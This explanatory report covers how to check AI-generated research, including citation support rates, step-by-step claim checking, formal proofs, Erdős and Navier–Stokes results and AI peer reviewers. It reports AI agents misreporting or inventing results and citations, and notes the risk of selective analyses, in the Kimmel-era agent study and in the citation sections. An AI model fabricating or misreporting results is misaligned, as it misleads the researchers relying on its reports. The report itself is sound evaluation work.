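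For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The pages supported the facts in the claims much less often, from 38.9% of claims for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

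These scores are probably somewhat too low, because the software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the citation wasn't intended to cover. The rule is defensible, since a reader can't tell which sentences the citation was for either.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back to the step that introduced them. They studied three open-source systems that divide the work among LLM agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Starting from a faulty sentence in the report, the method checks whether the input to the agent that wrote it supported the sentence and carried the right citations. If so, the method moves back one step and repeats the check.

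In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on notes that had none. The method stops at the first faulty step it meets on the way back, so when two steps share the blame, the later one gets all of it. The error rate of each step, measured against its own input, gives a different picture:

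| Step in AI-Q | Sampled outputs with an error |
|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% |
| Summaries of all the pages from one search | 62.0% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator's writing | 30.9% |

The other two systems also made far fewer mistakes when they summarized one document at a time, with error rates of 0.9% and 14.9%. Facts seem to get separated from their sources mainly when a model merges several documents. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher's notes with the original extracts, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, although each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

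How much of each source the model reads also matters. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, ran a small model on a laptop and gave it the papers that a human author had cited on the same question. When the model saw the first 400 characters of each paper, software judged that its sources supported 37% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, they supported 58%. So a model can have the right papers and still cite them for claims they don't support.

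It helps to ask for fewer sources, give the model the full text where possible, and have it quote the passage behind each claim. A quotation makes checking quicker, but the user still has to look it up in the paper because the model may have invented or altered it.

### How to check one claim

The check starts with the sentence in the manuscript and the full text of the cited work.

1. Split the sentence into separate claims, each of which could be false on its own. If the sentence has several references, note which claims each one is meant to support.
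2. Find the passage. Search the full text for the numbers and main terms, and look in the tables as well as the abstract. If the passage only repeats a result from another paper, go to that paper.
3. Grade each claim. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader could have written the claim from the passage alone. It partly supports the claim if it justifies only a weaker or narrower version. Otherwise it does not support it, even if the claim happens to be true.
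4. Check the population, direction and size of the effect. A result in mice does not support a claim about patients, and a correlation does not support a claim about a cause. Look at whether a change is relative or absolute, and what the starting level was.
5. Check for retraction. Look at the publisher's page, the PubMed record and the Retraction Watch database for retractions, corrections and expressions of concern. For a preprint, look for a withdrawal or a later version.

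Suppose an assistant drafting a review writes, "More searching makes the citations of AI research agents 42% less accurate, whichever model they use," and cites Onweller and colleagues, who did test this.

The sentence contains three claims: that more searching lowers citation accuracy, that the drop is 42%, and that it happens with every model. The abstract reports that accuracy "drops by approximately 42% on average across two frontier models" as the number of tool calls rises from 2 to 150. Someone who stopped there would accept the first two claims and object only to the third. But the full text gives separate results for the two models:

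| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper partly supports the first claim. The claim has the direction of the result right, but the result comes from only two models, and "accuracy" here means the share of cited claims whose facts the source supports.

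The second claim gets the size of the drop wrong. GPT-5.4 fell by 61.9 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22.1, an average of 42.0 points. The two models started at about 79% on average, so a 42% drop would have left them at 46%. They ended at 37%, a drop of 53%. The assistant copied the number correctly from the abstract, which used a percent sign for percentage points.

The third claim has no support. Onweller and colleagues varied the search limit for only two of their 14 models, and one of those declined nearly three times as much as the other.

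The tables also leave out how many citations each percentage is based on, and the samples may be small, which is a good reason not to rely on the precise figures. With a limit of ten calls, for instance, 92.3% of Claude's links worked and the sources supported 74.4% of its claims, which is what 36 and 29 out of 39 would give.

The paper is a preprint, so the last step is to look for a withdrawal notice or a revised version. If there is neither, the author can replace the sentence with one that the paper supports: "In a test of two models, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150."

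### How far to trust the published rates

Most studies of citation support use an LLM judge, because reading thousands of papers by hand would take too long. A judge that reads only the abstract can reject a good citation if the supporting number is only in a table, or accept a bad one if the abstract overstates the result.

Jeong had a sample of 149 citations graded again using the full text, and 16.1% gave no support to the claims they were cited for. This is close to the 15.9% found using abstracts, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be from 11% to 23%.

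The choice of judge makes a bigger difference. The two judges in the main audit put the rate at 15.9% and 10.6%, a difference of more than 200 citations. On a sample of 118, they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.755). They agreed much less with people who weren't medical experts (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51), who flagged fewer citations. No medical experts have checked the grades yet. Two models may agree because they share tendencies, so their agreement is not enough to show that either is right.

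Errors can also occur when claims are extracted, before the judge assesses them. In Jeong's first pass, about 11% of the extracted "claims" were only fragments of references. They contained nothing to assess, so the judge marked them as unsupported. Jeong corrected this before calculating the final rates. Anyone who runs a similar audit should read a few dozen of the extracted claims before trusting the totals.

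Like other model output, reference answers written by an LLM can cite real papers that do not support the claim. Jeong generated some reference answers to help draft the grading rules, and nearly all of their PubMed identifiers existed. But a check of about 360 of their citations found that roughly 74% did not support the claim. A benchmark that treated these answers as correct would have rewarded models for repeating the errors.

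Some benchmarks don't measure support, even though their names suggest they do. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", uses 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references to test only whether a cited work exists and whether the reference gives its details correctly. GPTZero's checker caught 72% of the fakes, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the references support the claims they are cited for.

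ScholarQABench does measure support. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built it from nearly 3,000 questions that call for a search of the scientific literature. They use two measures, which differ from the recall and precision of an error checker. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation whose citations support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there. The main score combines the two:

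F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

On 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o without search scored 0.1 out of 100, partly because most of the papers it cited did not exist. Given passages from real papers, it scored 31.1. OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers and revises its own drafts, scored 47.9 with a small model trained for the task. The rival system PaperQA2 scored 48.0. When Asai and colleagues removed the component that picks the most relevant passages, OpenScholar's score fell to 28.2.

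Citations are scored one sentence at a time, so a sentence fails if its source appears only in the next sentence. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this method may underestimate citation accuracy, so a score of 47.9 doesn't mean that half of the citations are wrong.

OpenScholar is said to cite sources as accurately as human experts. The result that has received the most attention, reported in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), is that 16 scientists preferred its answers to those of human experts 51% of the time. This is weak evidence about citation accuracy. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open and read the cited papers. In a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, only 9% gave citations as a main reason. OpenScholar's answers were also twice as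 long as the human ones, and the scientists liked their wider coverage.

Human authors miscite sources often enough that zero errors is the wrong standard for a model. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources they cited. About 16.9% of the citations were inaccurate, and about half of these (8.0% of all citations) were major errors. Accuracy did not clearly improve over time.

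Comparing 8.0% for people with 10.6% to 15.9% for the agents suggests that the agents were somewhat worse at citing sources. The 16.9% figure for people is less comparable with Jeong's 15.9% because it includes minor errors, many of which Jeong's judges would probably have graded as partial support.

Even this comparison is rough. The human figure comes from people checking published articles, whereas an LLM graded the agents on unsettled questions, mostly from abstracts. The two judges also differ by about as much as people and agents do. In a fair test, experts and models would answer the same questions, and specialists would grade every citation against the full text without knowing whether an expert or a model wrote it.

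## Checking analyses, proofs and claims of discovery

A reader can check a citation by opening the cited work, but checking a new result requires redoing the analysis, going through the proof or repeating the experiment. A model can now produce an analysis or a proof in hours, so checking often takes longer than the research.

### Analyses and code

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. A run typically ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them. Without seeing the code or the cited papers, the experts ran their own analyses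 or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The test included only 19 synthesis statements, so the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap between synthesis and the other two types is still larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02). Edison Scientific ran the test itself and chose the reports, which it calls representative, so other datasets may give different figures.

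One of the runs shows how a synthesis can fail even when the numbers are right. Kosmos analysed the chemistry of mouse brains in a cooled state that protects them from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most changed substances almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data (R² = 0.998), and it reached the same conclusion, that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out the alternative that the brains were making new ones. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brains were making it, so Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule this out. Rerunning the code would give the same correlations, so it wouldn't reveal that the conclusion was unsupported.

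Rerunning the analysis is still the best place to start, because it takes little effort and exposes missing files, hidden manual steps and numbers that the code never produced. The rerun should begin from the raw data, because a cleaned file that the assistant prepared may already contain the mistake. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes asking several research agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models did not consistently build an accurate dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after her team gave the agents a conventional program for the retrieval. A checker can catch many such errors by repeating the database search by hand and comparing the number of records.

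Rerunning the code repeats any mistake in it, so the checker should also recompute the two or three most important numbers without using that code. A colleague who has the raw data and a description of the method, but not the code, can do this well. The experts who graded Kosmos worked in much the same way.

Inputs with known answers expose errors in the method itself. Suppose an assistant writes code to compare 300 cells from three treated mice with 300 cells from three untreated mice, and the code treats the cells as 600 independent measurements. Feed it made-up data in which the treatment does nothing, but a tenth of the variation among cells comes from differences between mice. With 100 cells per mouse, the variance of each group's average is larger than the code assumes by a factor of

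1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The code therefore inflates its test statistic by a factor of √10.9, or 3.3. It will report p < 0.05 in about 55% of these datasets, compared with 5% for a sound test. Another useful check is to plant an effect of known size in the made-up data and see whether the code recovers it.

The hardest thing to check is whether a person or program chose an analysis for its result. If an assistant tries 20 independent versions of an analysis and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An assistant can try 20 versions in a few minutes. Kosmos runs an average of 166 data analyses at a time without supervision, and if each tested for one effect that did not exist, about eight would be significant. The researcher should fix the main analysis in advance, keep a log of everything the assistant ran, and repeat the analysis with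 other reasonable choices, such as a different rule for outliers. A result that disappears under most of these choices depends more on the choice of analysis than on the data.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that working code is weak evidence of good research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model normally receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

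The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation on rented processors. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every result. The original authors still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

Their objections were mostly about the choice of data and the reasoning. One author wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and the review noted that the personality traits in the study looked hand-picked. In the other project, the agent tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. If anything, the agents had dropped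 attractive claims in favour of negative results. A search for misconduct or a rerun of the analysis would therefore have missed these problems. Someone who knew the field had to ask why the agent had used these data and whether they could support the conclusion.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the team also disclose that they are publicly sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same faults, and the agents' own AI reviewers also kept recommending rejection.

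### What a proof assistant guarantees

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can remove much of this judgement. A proof in ordinary mathematical writing skips steps that the author expects the reader to fill in, and those steps can contain errors. A proof assistant allows no such gaps, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the formal proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and axioms (the basic assumptions). If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

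The remaining technical risks are small. The kernel could have a bug, or the author could have added an assumption that amounts to the conclusion. Lean also accepts the keyword "sorry" in place of a proof, with only a warning. A single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, which reveals an added assumption or a "sorry".

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, and so on), which include no negatives. The claim that a − b + b always equals a is therefore false for these numbers, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. A convention like this can turn a hard conjecture into an easy or meaningless one. A specialist has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

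Writing formal proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few researchers did it, but models have changed this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called LeanMarathon that formalized seven theorems from two papers without leaving any "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof. The main obstacle now is that only a tiny part of the research literature has been formalized in Lean, so formalizing a proof that depends on a recent theorem may also mean formalizing that theorem.

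### From 700 problems to 13 solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a large number of conjectures, and Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website that labels each one as open or solved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind spent a week running an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the answers:

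| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions found by the agent | 5 |

The automatic checker passed 137 answers that were fundamentally flawed, more than two-thirds of those that people could grade. A proof assistant would have rejected these, but not the 50 answers that were valid proofs of the wrong statement. In most of those 50, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia used a different one from the website. In a few cases the website had left out a condition or copied the problem wrongly. For problem 75, the website had copied Erdős accurately, but his own paper contained the mistake, so Aletheia's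 correct and nontrivial proof didn't address the intended problem.

Eight of the 13 remaining solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia had located five of them itself, and for the other three it had produced a solution before people found the earlier one. The team once counted nine solutions as new, but reduced that to five as it searched further and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues say that establishing what was already known, and what each problem really meant, took longer than any other step, including checking the proofs. The experts thought none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

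A formal proof does not protect against this. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved Problem 397, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalized the proof in Lean. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem turned out to be from a 2012 test for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake about novelty in October 2025, when one of its managers, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful work, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately describes it as locating published solutions to ten problems.

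A model can also repeat a solution from its training data without citing it or giving any sign in its output that it is doing so. Feng's team read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three rediscovered solutions and found no direct copying, but they could not rule out that Aletheia had absorbed the ideas in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

### OpenAI's proofs

The Erdős problems in the case study were mostly obscure rather than difficult. A harder and better-known problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an unreleased system that such a flow can break down, along with a version of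 the proof in Lean.

Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. The Lean version probably helps explain why they were willing to say so this quickly about a 166-page manuscript. With it, an outside checker only has to check whether the formal statement matches the prize problem. For example, the statement must require the fluid to have some viscosity, because without it the equations become the Euler equations, which are a separate problem.

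Mathematicians were much less happy with the written proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown said it would need serious rewriting to be useful. A correct proof settles the question even if nobody understands it, but other researchers can't learn methods from it to use on the next problem.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 groups of results, including claimed proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would have caught the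 sign error, but it doesn't check citations.

Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Both could be right if the audit and the experts found it independently.

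Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof as of late November. People have to check the rest by reading them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the results. For now, an unformalized manuscript from the collection is best treated as a lead. Anyone who wants to build on one should look for a later correction or a formal proof, and otherwise check the argument themselves.

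Checking a proof can be hard even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Unclear writing makes an error in a proof much harder to find, though it doesn't mean the proof is wrong.

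### Discoveries in the laboratory

A claim about nature needs evidence beyond reasoning and code. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026) announced that Claude agents had found a new system involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins, and one agent noticed an odd pattern in the DNA of jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A long row of repeated sequences sat next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The row resembled the repeats of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

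Parts of this claim are easy to check. For example, anyone with the sequences can confirm that the repeats exist. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, also report that the repeats produce large amounts of RNA when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This finding draws on data from an earlier experiment, which other groups can reanalyse. The system's function is still unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

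To find out, biologists would have to remove or alter the repeats and see what changes in the virus or its host. Another laboratory should then repeat the experiment with its own materials. A contaminated sample or a peculiar bacterial strain can affect every measurement that one group makes, and reanalysing the group's data will give the same wrong answer each time. Replication can catch this, so a claim of discovery by an AI system needs the same laboratory work as any other. Kosmos's statistical finding that high blood levels of one enzyme may protect the heart against scarring also needs this work, because the enzyme may turn out to have no effect even if the analysis is sound.

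Novelty became the more heated issue. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across them in 2022 and had shared unpublished drafts about them with Claude. He says his group also identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that he and others had known about Mestre's work for years.

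Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. This may well be true, since the group hadn't published, and a literature search can't find unpublished work. But a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 covering reverse transcriptases, including the ones he found. A check for novelty should therefore cover patents, preprints and theses, and include asking a few specialists before the announcement. Asking specialists would probably have been the quickest way to find the earlier work here, as it was for some of the Erdős problems.

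Even if Mestre had the idea earlier, that doesn't show that Claude used his work. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. Yoon and colleagues also point to session records in which Claude picks out the repeats by examining the DNA directly. These records are decent evidence that the agents did not need a hint, but they can't show what the model absorbed in training, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Mestre told The New York Times, in the article that The Irish Times republished, that coincidences happen and that he can't be sure.

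A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this. It says it started after hearing rumours of their progress, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and it recognizes their priority on the separate problem they had solved. Lean can't settle who is right. Researchers who share unpublished ideas with an assistant would do well to check the provider's terms on training and keep dated copies of their work, which at least show what they knew and when.

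### What checking costs

In most of these cases, machines produced the result in hours or days, and people then had weeks or months of checking to do. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, redoing the 55 analyses in the audit and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature claims would take 117 hours, not counting any work on the synthesis statements. Kosmos takes at most 12 hours to produce three or four reports.

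| Case | Generating | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI research papers | Six days each, with under half of the $3,000 credit spent | Days of work by an expert on each question |
| Erdős problems | One week for 700 problems | People graded about 200 answers to find 13 meaningful ones |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro time per result, on average | Cheap where a Lean proof exists; otherwise a specialist has to read each argument |
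| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents | 17 hours for a model to produce the Lean proof, plus expert time to confirm the statement |
| Enzyme system | 21 hours, with about 950 agents | Laboratory work of unknown length; the function is still unknown |

The enzyme search used about 210 million tokens, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of Astra's output, the search would cost about $10,500, which would cover a laboratory scientist's pay for only a short time.

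If a specialist needed a week to check each of the 372 groups of results in the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take one person more than seven years. At three hours for each group, a single chat session would take about 47 days to generate them, not counting failed attempts. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems in all. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones its model couldn't solve, which would help others judge how selective the published set is.

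The success rate matters as much as the time per check. If generating a candidate costs g, checking it costs c, and a share s of candidates turn out to be good, then each good result costs

(g + c)/s

In the Erdős study, s was 6.5%. If checking took three hours per answer, each meaningful solution would require about 46 hours of expert checking. Making the model faster or cheaper would not reduce that time, but a filter that doubled s without discarding good answers would halve it. Feng and colleagues similarly complain that people who claim AI is accelerating science tend to count the successes and leave out the hours spent on wrong answers and on searching for earlier solutions.

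Lean lowers c for checking proofs, which is why Navier–Stokes is the exception in the table. Formalizing that proof took about a fifth as long as finding it, and anyone can now rerun the check. A group that plans to release many proofs can therefore spare its readers most of the checking by formalizing them before publication. No comparable tool exists yet for choosing the right data, establishing that an idea is new or finding out what an enzyme does.

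## How well people and models catch errors, and how to divide the review

Expert time is usually the scarcest resource in checking, and using it well requires knowing which errors experts catch, which errors software catches, and how often both miss the same ones. Researchers can measure a reviewer's recall by planting known errors in a paper and counting the share that the reviewer reports. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is harder to measure because somebody has to judge every report, and several studies leave it out.

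### What human reviewers find

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which predates language models, researchers planted nine major errors in each of three reports of randomized medical trials and sent the reports to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the weaknesses of peer review. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

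These figures may slightly understate how many errors reviewers can catch, since a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without looking for a third. But authors who rely on peer review should still expect each reviewer to miss most of their mistakes.

Human reviewers do much better on precision. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers that could read the same manuscripts and any code and supplementary files. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

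| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful (p = 0.009). For the other two models, that share was about the same as the best human's. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the AI, but the limit may have helped the models by letting them leave out weak points.

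Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, not much more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.28). Experts therefore often disagree about which criticisms are wrong. Nobody knows how many errors the 82 papers contain, so we can't calculate any reviewer's recall from this study.

### What models find

In 2025, models were poor at finding errors in whole papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, with recall of 21.1% and precision of 6.1%. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

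The precision figure is probably too low, because SPOT counts a flag as false unless it matches one of the 91 listed errors. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that models were finding real errors missing from the list. But in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The team examined 316 flags and confirmed 83.2% of them, though most were minor. If papers in other fields contain similar numbers of mistakes, some of the o3 flags that SPOT counted as false were right.

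Google has since tested newer software on part of SPOT, the 29 equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which splits a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). These results are not directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, which the paper lists beside them, because that figure covers all of SPOT and comes from a stricter grader. Because the sample is small, PAT's true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The model could also have seen some of the public notices about these errors in training.

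Three studies from 2026 avoided that problem by planting new errors:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. Their best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program from a Chicago research group (not from OpenAI), running on GPT-5.5.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information that readers need.
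- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. They tested twelve systems, including their own, called SKEPTHICAL, and also ran each system on clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms.

| System | Errors to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Son and colleagues) | 91 acknowledged errors | 21.1% | 6.1% |
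| GPT-5 checker (Bianchi and colleagues) | 90 planted in AI papers | 60.0% | 83.2%, on other papers |
| PAT (Jayaram and colleagues) | 29 acknowledged errors in mathematics | 89.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Planted in 24 papers | 71.6% | Not measured |
| GPT-5.5 (Litvak) | 100 planted in psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| SKEPTHICAL (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 177 planted in astrophysics | 70.6% | At most 97.2% |
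| SKEPTHICAL | 180 planted in machine learning | 76.7% | At most 96.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with a long prompt (same study) | 177 planted in astrophysics | 61.3% | At most 96.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with a long prompt | 180 planted in machine learning | 81.1% | At most 87.0% |

The last four precision figures are upper limits because the study counted only clearly false flags as false, and left out ambiguous ones.

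The best systems found 60% to 90% of the planted errors, compared with about 30% for the *BMJ* reviewers. The gap is large, but none of these studies gave people and models the same errors. Language models wrote many of the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be unusually easy for other models to notice.

The results also depend heavily on the instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. With a 978-line prompt listing what to check, it found 37.3%. The same change raised the share found by Claude Code, a coding agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. Someone who pastes a manuscript into a chat window and asks for a review may therefore get much lower recall than the published figures.

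Claude Code could download papers in this test, but it never opened a cited paper to check a claim. SKEPTHICAL, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Retrieving the papers made little difference in machine learning, where models seem to know the literature better. Requiring this check is safer than leaving it to the model.

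False alarms were most common in mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. These rates are uncertain because SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags, which could also have favoured SKEPTHICAL. Other language models did most of the remaining grading, and a person checked the results for only one paper.

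Models are particularly bad at detecting what a paper leaves out. Litvak found that the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, he removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged the possibility that the authors had measured other things and left them out, although a careful reviewer would.

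High recall also meant many comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 errors. The eleven systems in his main comparison made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, before duplicates were removed. Some comments about problems that hadn't been planted were surely correct, but he didn't measure how many.

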